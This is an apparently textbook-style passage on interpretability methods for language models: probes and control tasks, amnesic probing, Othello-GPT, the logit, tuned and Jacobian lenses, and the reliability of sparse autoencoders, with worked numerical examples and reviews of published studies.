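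A nonlinear probe, usually a small MLP, can also find properties that no single direction captures. The main argument for linear probes is that attention heads and MLPs both start by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so the next component could directly extract any property that a linear probe can decode. The argument for nonlinear probes is that a model may encode a useful property nonlinearly. But a nonlinear probe may itself compute the property from other information in the activation.

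### Decoding a property before the model computes it

The toy network's neuron, ReLU(a + b − 1), computes "a AND b", but a linear probe can decode the same property from the inputs alone. A probe that gives each input a weight of 1 and predicts "yes" when a + b is greater than 1.5 is correct for all four input pairs, and deleting the neuron would not change its accuracy.

No linear probe can decode XOR from the inputs. Let s(a, b) be the probe's score. Because the score is a weighted sum plus a constant,

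s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0)

To decode XOR, a linear probe would need both scores on the left to be below the threshold and both on the right to be above it, which is impossible if the two sums are equal. It can get at most three of the four pairs right. A nonlinear probe with one hidden neuron can get all four right by computing n = ReLU(a + b − 1) itself and then a + b − 2n.

| Activations that the probe receives | AND, linear probe | XOR, linear probe | XOR, nonlinear probe |
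|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| a, b and the neuron's output n | 100% | 100% | 100% |

High probe accuracy shows that the information is available in the activation. It does not show that the model has already computed the property, since the AND probe succeeds before the neuron acts. It also does not show that the model uses the property, since a linear probe can decode XOR from a, b and n even if no later part of the network uses it. Low accuracy does not show that the information is absent, since a and b determine XOR even though a linear probe on a and b alone fails.

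### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this problem with probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. The activations came from ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks instead of a transformer. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45. If "dog" drew the tag for adverbs, it kept that tag in every sentence. These random tags have no linguistic pattern, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

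selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP was a tenth of a percentage point more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably help.

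Selectivity can also reverse the ranking of two layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make the word itself easier to identify, which helps a probe to memorise tags.

This explanation also reveals a weakness in the measure, because a probe's score on the control task depends partly on how clearly the representation encodes word identity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a method that probes the model through a prompt. It scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By this measure, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the same study suggested the opposite. The study concludes that random labels do not guarantee that success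 on the control task comes from the probe alone.

A good control therefore has to match the shortcut a particular probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would succeed when patched in elsewhere. Early positions succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. In one control, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat this control on AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. The average margin was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

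Another approach is to penalise the probe's complexity directly. Barez and colleagues describe probes based on minimum description length, where a property counts as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it.

### Removing a property

Controls help to show that a property is in the activation, but testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention. Yanai Elazar and colleagues proposed one in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They remove from the activations whatever a linear probe can use to predict the property, let the model continue and measure the change in its behaviour. For a probe with direction w, the edited activation is

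h̃ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

If h = (2, 1) and w = (1, 1), then h · w = 3 and ‖w‖² = 2, so h̃ = (2, 1) − 1.5 × (1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5). The probe's weighted sum is now 0, as it would be for any other activation after this step. A new probe may still find the property along a different direction, so the procedure keeps training new probes and removing their directions until linear probes do no better than guessing.

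Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT and found that high probe accuracy does not imply that the model uses the property to predict words. For example, probes could decode where phrases begin and end, but removing this information hardly affected BERT's predictions, whereas removing part-of-speech information made them considerably worse. They also used the method to re-examine the hypothesis, based on probing, that BERT follows the order of a traditional language-processing pipeline.

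If removing a property from a model's representations doesn't change the model's behaviour, the model may still use that property, because a redundant copy or another route may have compensated, as happens when researchers ablate attention heads. If behaviour gets worse, the removal may have damaged other information. Comparing the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions only partly controls for this, since random directions may be less likely to overlap with other information the model needs.

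Barez and colleagues describe a complementary test that patches only the part of an activation lying along the probe's direction. The researcher takes that part from a run on an input that has the property and inserts it into a run on an input that lacks the property. If the output changes accordingly, the information along that direction is sufficient to affect the model's behaviour.

### Othello-GPT

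The best-known study to combine probing with intervention used Othello, a game in which black and white take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip enemy discs they enclose. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model saw each game only as a list of squares, without the board or the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move only about 0.01% of the time. A move's legality depends on the colours of discs across the board, so the researchers wanted to know whether the model tracked the board or relied on superficial patterns in the lists.

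"Emergent World Representations" trained a probe for each square of an Othello board to predict whether it was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about 20% of the time at best, not far below their error on an untrained copy of the network. Nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% on an untrained copy. The comparison suggests that training put information about the board into the activations, but not that the model used it.

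To test this, Li and colleagues edited an activation by gradient descent until the probe's output corresponded to a board with one disc changed. They repeated the edit in several successive layers because later layers could otherwise restore the original board. They then checked whether the model's predictions fitted the edited board. If that board allowed ten moves, for example, they counted the illegal moves among the model's ten highest-ranked moves and the legal moves missing from them. The average fell from 2.68 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06, which is hard to explain by memorised sequences of moves.

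In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that the model represents each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The earlier linear probes had failed because researchers had trained them to predict whether each disc was black or white. That failure had suggested that the model stored the board in a nonlinear form, but linear probes trained with the new labels were more than 99% accurate in the later layers.

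The relation between the two sets of labels is XOR. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move, and let t be 1 if that player is white. An occupied square is black when exactly one of m and t is 1:

| Player to move | Disc | m | t | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | 1 | 0 | black |
| Black | yours | 0 | 0 | white |
| White | mine | 1 | 1 | white |
| White | yours | 0 | 1 | black |

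No linear probe can decode colour from m and t, even if each has its own direction in the residual stream. A nonlinear probe can combine them, so it could have done part of the computation attributed to Othello-GPT. Absolute colours are of little use to the model, because the rules are the same for both players.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg then moved activations along the linear probe's direction to change a disc from "yours" to "mine" or the reverse. This reduced the average error from about 2.7 to about 0.1, which matched the earlier and more elaborate edits. The model therefore uses a representation close to the one the linear probes found. What a probe finds also depends heavily on the researcher's labels, since the same linear method had failed on the same model when the labels were black and white.

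### Reading a feature and changing it

In Othello-GPT, one direction served well both for reading the board and for editing it. This need not be so when features overlap. Suppose an activation is the sum of two features with directions φ₁ = (1, 0) and φ₂ = (0.6, 0.8), present with strengths α₁ and α₂:

h = α₁(1, 0) + α₂(0.6, 0.8)

The dot product of h with φ₁ is α₁ + 0.6α₂, so it includes some of the second feature. To isolate the first, a probe needs a direction whose dot product is 1 with φ₁ and 0 with φ₂. That direction is (1, −0.75), because 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0. If both features have strength 1, then h = (1.6, 0.8). Its dot product with φ₁ = (1, 0) is 1.6, while its dot product with (1, −0.75) is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, the correct strength.

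An edit that changes only the first feature has to move the activation along (1, 0). Moving it along the probe's direction would also change the second feature:

| Vector added to h | Change in α₁ | Change in α₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | 0 |
| (1, −0.75) | +1.5625 | −0.9375 |

The best direction for reading a feature gives a readout that the other features don't affect. Steering works best along a direction that changes the feature without changing the others. These directions are the same when the features are orthogonal, but they can differ considerably when many features share a space. The reading direction corresponds to an MLP neuron's key, and the steering direction to its value.

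The example also shows how amnesic probing can go wrong. Removing the probe's direction from h = (1.6, 0.8) gives (0.96, 1.28), which equals 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8). This eliminates the first feature but also raises the second feature's strength from 1 to 1.6. If the model's behaviour then changed, a researcher might attribute to the first feature an effect that came from the second. Subtracting α₁(1, 0) instead would have removed the first feature and left the second unchanged.

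Researchers can often estimate a steering direction by taking the average activation on inputs with a property and subtracting the average on inputs without it. In the example, if the second feature is equally common and strong in both groups, its contribution cancels and the difference points along (1, 0). If the two features tend to occur together, the difference also includes some of φ₂.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

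A probe needs labelled examples of a property that the researcher already has in mind. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs neither. It treats an intermediate activation as if it were the final one and applies the model's own last normalisation and unembedding matrix:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The logit lens gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Because each layer adds to the same residual stream, the method often works well in late layers, where researchers can see how the prediction changes from one layer to the next. It is less reliable in earlier layers, which may represent the same information in different directions.

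The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a matrix A and a constant vector d for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Ah + d))

Training adjusts A and d so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The trained lens predicts the output well even from early layers, but it can hide the intermediate steps. It is in effect a probe for the model's final answer, so it may succeed by exploiting correlations before the model has computed that answer.

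*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. To name the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, the model has to identify Mars and then recall that Mars is red. The logit lens gave "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but meaningless fragments below about 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens gave "red" at every layer from 38% of the depth onwards, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect, and the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant d, which is the same for every input.

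### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, designed their own method to find concepts that a model could put into words, including ones it is not about to mention. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how a small change in an activation would affect later outputs on average. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes, in which each entry gives the rate at which one output number changes with one input number. For each layer, the researchers compute

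J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the residual stream at position t in that layer, and h_final(t′) is the final residual stream at the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts. The lens then works like the others:

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens.

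Averaging over prompts separates a direction's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one context. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the logit of "spider" by 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6 on four prompts, and the logit of "8" by 0, 0, 0.8 and 0. The third prompt asks how many legs a spider has. The slopes from that prompt alone would suggest that the direction means "8". The averages are 0.4 for "spider" and 0.2 for "8", so the J-lens ranks "spider" above "8" for this direction.

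In one experiment on Sonnet 4.5, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Each token has its own J-lens vector. To swap two tokens, the researchers solve for the strength of each vector in the activation, allowing for any overlap between them, and then exchange the two strengths. When the vectors overlap, the swap reads and writes along different directions. For example, if the vectors were (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the swap would read the first vector's strength using (1, −0.75) and write its new strength using (1, 0). Everything in the activation outside the span of the two vectors stays the same.

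Across 50 factual prompts that required an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer implied by the new intermediate 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediates took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against the objection that the vector for "spider" might just contain some of the answer "8", in which case both swaps should work at the same depth.

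The researchers also compared the J-lens with probes. To get a probe direction for each unspoken intermediate, they averaged the activations over prompts that implied it and subtracted the average over all the intermediates. They then split this direction into a part that a few J-lens vectors could reproduce, typically 10–15% of its variance, and the remainder. Across 90 prompts, swapping only the first part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time. Swapping the much larger remainder did so 28% of the time, and 6% when they held the relevant J-lens strengths at their original values. Most of the probe direction therefore contributed little to the answers.

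### Information that the lens finds and misses

A concept may strongly affect one task and have no effect on another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the language's name for a different one. When they changed Spanish to French and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. With the same swap, the model still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens at similar rates in both tasks, so its presence did not show whether the model was using it.

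The lens can also miss information that the model uses. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, a model must track how many characters it has written on the current line. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping the vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, the lens did show numbers, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a difference between routine processing and flexible reasoning, but they cannot yet predict which tasks will need the concepts that the lens finds.

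The method causes some of the gaps. The lens has one vector per token, so a concept such as photosynthesis may show up only as the fragment "phot". Its output is also a list, which does not show how the concepts relate. The results were mostly unreadable in about the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, and the researchers could not tell whether those layers lacked such concepts or the lens failed to find them.

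*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* provides evidence that the lens was partly the cause. The R-lens changes how the calculation passes backwards through normalisation steps and MLPs, to stop errors from accumulating. In one model, the J-lens first showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 14, while the R-lens showed it in layer 2. In most of the models, removing the R-lens directions also reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens directions did. In the smallest models, the R-lens did not identify the right concept more often than the J-lens.

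In October 2026 Anthropic described the J++ lens, a further refinement. The original average gives every position equal weight, although some positions contribute very noisy slopes. The J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard groups that give poor results. It also includes the R-lens correction. The lens is still one matrix per layer, and in Anthropic's tests it found intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier version.

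Which lens does best depends on the test. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens did at every layer of GPT-2 small and at all but one layer of GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worst at predicting the output, which they attribute to its purpose. It did best on their own tests of whether a lens found a known intermediate concept. The GPT-2 experiment also found the J-lens worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which is harder to reconcile with its purpose. However, the experiment did not test whether the lenses found unspoken intermediate concepts.

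### A representation read through later transformations

The J-lens is used to study representations, but its results depend on what later layers do. For example, in the small AND network, the slope of ReLU(a + b − 1) with respect to a is 1 for the input (1,1) and 0 for the other three pairs (software takes the slope at the corner of a ReLU to be 0), so the average is ¼. The same holds for b. If the neuron's constant were 0 instead of −1, the slope would be 1 for every pair except (0,0), and the average would be ¾.

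The inputs a and b are the same in both networks, so a probe trained on them would also be the same. A Jacobian lens would differ, because it includes the average effect of the next neuron. This is probably why it finds directions with larger effects on the output than the logit and tuned lenses do. In tests on questions with an unstated intermediate step, removing the Jacobian-lens direction changed the model's predictions about twice as much as removing the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens direction.

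The average also discards most of the detail about those transformations. A single matrix combines the effects of every attention head and MLP between one layer and the end of the model, over a thousand prompts, so it cannot show which heads or MLPs turned "spider" into "8". It contains nothing about the earlier layers that produced "spider" from a description of an animal that spins webs.

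## Do sparse autoencoders find the features a model uses?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns which directions recur in a model's activations. People or other language models work out afterwards what each direction stands for, so an SAE isn't limited to properties that a researcher has thought to label, as a probe is, or to concepts that a single token can name, as the Jacobian lens is. Researchers hoped that the directions an SAE learns would be the model's own features, separated out of superposition.

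### Rebuilding an activation from a few directions

An encoder turns an activation x into a long list of numbers, f, most of which are zero. A decoder then uses the list to rebuild the activation:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry of f is the activation of one unit. The unit's direction is its column in W_dec, usually scaled to length 1, and the directions together make up the dictionary. Papers call the units "features" or "latents". "Unit" is the safer word here, because researchers dispute whether they are features of the model. In its original form, the autoencoder learns by minimising

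‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, increases with the size of the entries of f and so pushes most of them to zero. The constant λ sets the balance between the two. A dictionary usually has many more directions than x has numbers, so without a constraint like this the autoencoder could reconstruct x perfectly without separating it into features.

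For example, suppose x has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). The encoder's rows are (1, −0.75), (0, 1.25) and (−1, 0), and the constants are zero. For x = (2.6, 0.8), the rows give 2, 1 and −2.6, and the ReLU sets the last to 0. The decoder returns

2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

which is exactly x, rebuilt from two of the three directions. The encoder's rows differ from the decoder's directions for the same reason that the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the best direction for changing it.

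The L1 penalty has a side effect. If λ is 0.2, the exact answer costs 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.6. Lowering the first activation to 1.9 adds a squared error of 0.01 but cuts the penalty to 0.58, for a total of 0.59. The autoencoder therefore learns to understate how strongly its units are present. Later variants enforce sparsity in other ways, several of which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*:

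| Variant | How it keeps f sparse |
|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Penalises the sum of the activations |
| TopK | Keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero |
| BatchTopK | Keeps k activations per input on average, so some inputs get more than others |
| JumpReLU | Sets an activation to zero if it falls below a threshold learned for that unit |

### How a unit gets its label

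To label a unit, researchers run the model on a large body of text, collect the passages that activate the unit most and look for what those passages have in common. A language model usually writes the description, and researchers score it by how well a model can use it to predict the unit's activity on new text. As with neurons, researchers can also use the model's later weights to list the output tokens that the unit promotes.

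A label based on activating text describes when a unit fires, not what the rest of the model does as a result. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tested how well such labels predict a unit's effects. They gave Anthropic's Claude a description based only on activating text and asked whether the unit promotes particular tokens. It did promote half of them, and Claude was right 74% of the time on average. The labels carried some information about effects but left out a good deal. This was also a favourable case, because the model being studied had only one layer and its units acted on the logits almost directly.

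A label can also look more accurate than it is when it is checked only against a unit's strongest examples. One unit in the same study responded to Arabic script, which made up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the unit was active. That share was 98% where the unit was strongly active but 25% where it was barely active, so "Arabic script" is a poor description of the unit's weak activations. The unit also did not fire on some Arabic text, such as several instances of the prefix "al-", on which a different unit fired.

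### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues studied a model with a single MLP of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 units on 8 billion of its activations, and looked most closely at one with 4,096. When they subtracted the contribution of a unit they had labelled Arabic from the activations and let the model continue, Arabic tokens became less likely. When they held the unit at its highest observed value, the model generated Arabic text, even after a prompt that only counted from 1 to 10.

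"Towards Monosemanticity" argues that if a unit has the effect its label suggests, that effect is unlikely to be a product of the autoencoder's training, because the autoencoder is trained only on activations and not on what later parts of the model do with them. The paper also describes an autoencoder trained on a second transformer, identical except for its random starting weights. It contained an Arabic unit whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the Arabic unit from the first transformer.

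To test whether the method would work on large models, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it in *Scaling Monosemanticity* to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Their dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units, and fewer than 300 units were active on an average token. Some units responded to a concept across several languages and in images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text.

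One unit fired on errors in computer code, including misspelt variable names and division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers gave the model correct code and set this unit to three times its maximum activation, the model produced a false error message. When they gave it faulty code and set the unit to a large negative value, it predicted the output the code would have produced without the fault. In the best-known experiment, they set a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum, and the model described itself as the bridge.

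These interventions show that the directions can influence the model in ways that fit their labels. They are weaker evidence about ordinary operation, in which no unit reaches ten times its maximum. Removing a unit's normal contribution from text on which it fires, as in the Arabic experiment, is better evidence that the model uses that direction. Templeton and colleagues chose examples with clear interpretations, so the examples do not show whether a typical unit would give similar results. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of units were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

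### Autoencoders on untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) report, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, that autoencoders often get high interpretability scores even on models that have learned nothing. A high score therefore does not by itself show that an autoencoder has found features the model learned. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They trained autoencoders on both versions and had a language model describe 100 units from each.

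The main score came from a test in which a second language model is given a unit's description and some text with marked tokens, and predicts whether the unit fires on those tokens. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. Many reconstruction measures were also similar. Scores fell almost to chance in a control where each token received a new random embedding every time it appeared, so the test was not simply too easy.

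A likely reason is that the text itself has structure. If a word always enters the network as the same vector, even random layers will pass on a recognisable trace of it, and a unit that fires on that word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how many different tokens activate each unit. Units became less tied to single tokens in the later layers of trained models, but not in those of random models. The gap in scores was also larger in the smaller models, which fits an earlier result. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and found many units for single words but little else they could interpret.

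So the trained models contained something the random ones lacked, but the standard score did not measure it. A high score means that someone can predict when a unit fires, but the unit may not reflect anything the model learned.

### Autoencoders with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. In their "soft-frozen" version, each dictionary direction starts at random and has to stay close to its starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) If the standard tests detect learned features, they reasoned, a normally trained autoencoder should easily beat this one. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, it did not:

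| Test | Trained normally | Soft-frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy in detecting a concept from one unit | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The causal editing test takes a sentence about Paris and replaces the values of some units with their values for Tokyo. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The test learns which units to transfer, so a high score shows that transferring some set of units can produce the edit, which is possible even if no single unit in the set means anything. The result on this test is still the most surprising in the table, because an intervention might seem harder to pass by accident than a labelling test.

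The soft-frozen directions are less random than the name suggests. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, which has 2,304 dimensions, two random vectors typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The constraint therefore leaves the directions a lot of room to learn, and the encoder was not constrained at all. Fixing the directions completely did more damage, reducing the share of variance reconstructed to 0.58 and the causal editing score to around 0.6. Even so, scores that high for arbitrary directions are a reason to report such baselines routinely.

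Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 features out of a possible 3,200. The autoencoders had 3,200 units and the correct level of sparsity. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK autoencoder reconstructed about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 features, while a TopK autoencoder found 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as researchers expect in real text, TopK found 43% and the other three variants found 7–9%, almost all of them common features. All four reconstructed about 71% of the variance.

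Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary is right. One variant succeeded in the first experiment, so the failures there are not inherent in the method, but researchers studying a real model don't know its true features and can't use them to check which variant to believe. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the autoencoders themselves.

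### Different dictionaries for the same model

If an autoencoder found the features a model uses, training it again should give the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), the autoencoders saw the same activations in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. An algorithm matched each unit in one autoencoder to a unit in the other. A unit counted as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

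By this standard, two autoencoders with about 32,000 units each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their units. Two with about 131,000 units each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Even across nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an autoencoder's units appeared in none of the others. Some of these units had clear and accurate labels, so any one training run misses units that people would have found meaningful. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with more units. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK ones, although TopK did best on artificial data with a known answer.

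*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial explanation. With 96 seeds on GPT-2, most units reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none, and the first group was larger. On average, a unit reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than the earlier figures partly because only the decoder directions had to match and the dictionaries were smaller. The unstable units mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. Removing stable units damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four unstable units for every stable one to compensate for their lower activity.

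Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable units of different runs occupy similar regions of activation space. The runs may be finding the same regions but dividing them up differently. For example, if some activations spread evenly in all directions over a plane, any evenly spaced set of directions in the plane rebuilds them equally well, so two runs could choose sets that are rotated relative to each other. This explanation is plausible, but the unstable units span the equivalent of roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and regions that large overlap to some extent whatever they contain.

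The features found also depend on the dictionary's size. Bricken and colleagues found one unit for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512 units, and three in a dictionary of 4,096. They conjectured that larger dictionaries approach an ideal set of features in finer detail. Leask and colleagues tested the stronger idea that some dictionary contains a complete list of features that cannot be divided further.

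They first moved units from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these units improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction, so it had been missing something. For example, a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 units had one for the phrase "make sure", and the 768-unit dictionary had nothing similar. Other units made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated what the smaller dictionary already covered.

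They then trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first, to see whether units in large dictionaries combine several simpler features. The unit for Albert Einstein split into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words beginning with a capital E. The penalty on activity encourages such combinations. Suppose "blue" and "square" are directions at right angles, each present with strength 1, and the penalty is λ per unit of activity. Two separate units incur a penalty of 2λ, while a single "blue square" unit reconstructs the same activation with an activity of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. A large enough dictionary will therefore tend to include a "blue square" unit, whether or not the model uses the combination as a single feature. The second autoencoder explained only about 55% of the variance in the first one's directions, so many of the units did not split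 cleanly.

The amount of training data also affects which units appear. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction on Gemma-2-2B was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the units matched under a strict test, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct activations almost equally well with hardly any units in common.

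### What the reconstruction leaves out

Every autoencoder also loses part of the activation. The ones for Claude 3 Sonnet failed to reconstruct up to 35% of the variance. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* separates such losses into linear error, nonlinear error and features missing from the dictionary. A larger dictionary can add missing features but does not necessarily correct errors in how the existing units reconstruct an activation.

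The missing part may or may not matter to the model. To find out, researchers put the reconstruction in place of the original activation, let the model continue and measure its loss. Many papers report the result as

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L)

Here L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss with the reconstruction, and L_zero is its loss with the activation set to zero. Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% with their main dictionary and 94.5% with a much larger one.

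Loss recovered can make a sparse autoencoder look better than it is, because it compares the autoencoder with setting a whole layer of the residual stream to zero, which ruins the model. Suppose the loss is 2 for the original model, 2.5 with the autoencoder's reconstruction and 12 with the layer set to zero. The loss recovered is 1 − 0.5/10 = 95%, yet the probability of the correct token falls by about 39% on a typical token. Readers cannot work out this fall from the percentage alone, and papers do not always report the three losses.

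A more informative measure is how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss as the model with the reconstruction inserted. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes OpenAI's TopK autoencoders for GPT-4. With a reconstruction from an autoencoder with 16 million units inserted, GPT-4 did about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. That is a large drop in performance for a change at a single layer, and inserting reconstructions at several layers may cause a larger one. However, converting loss to compute requires a reliable curve relating the two, which is hard to fit.

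Low loss is not the only aim, because an exact copy of the original activation would reconstruct it perfectly without explaining anything. But if a model performs like a much weaker one when its activations are replaced with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the autoencoder's active units cannot fully account for what the original model was using.

### Useful descriptions and single units

One reply to these results is that a description can be useful without being the only correct one. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, and Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes to find which suits the task. Researchers can also choose the span of text. In June 2026 Anthropic described autoencoders trained on the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation instead of on single tokens. Another model judged that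 the averaged units described a turn more completely than the single-token units in 77% of comparisons. The averaged units were worse for identifying a turn among ten random ones (74% against 95%), because they lose the details of wording.

This reply is reasonable, but it gives up the prospect of a complete list of features, which was part of the method's appeal. Someone who wants to show that a model has no feature for deception needs such a list, and a unit may be missing from one dictionary only because of that dictionary's size or training seed.

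Other researchers have tried to make the dictionaries more consistent. *Position* (2025), which argues that the field should prioritise consistency, reports that careful choices of architecture and training can achieve it. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) extended Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, by putting the units in a fixed order. This gave more consistent results on two models. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) constrains the weights for the same purpose. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the units of many runs and started a new autoencoder from those that reappeared most often, with no apparent loss in reconstruction.

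Consistency across runs is useful, but it does not show that the model uses the units, because an autoencoder whose directions were fixed at the same random values in every run would also be perfectly consistent.

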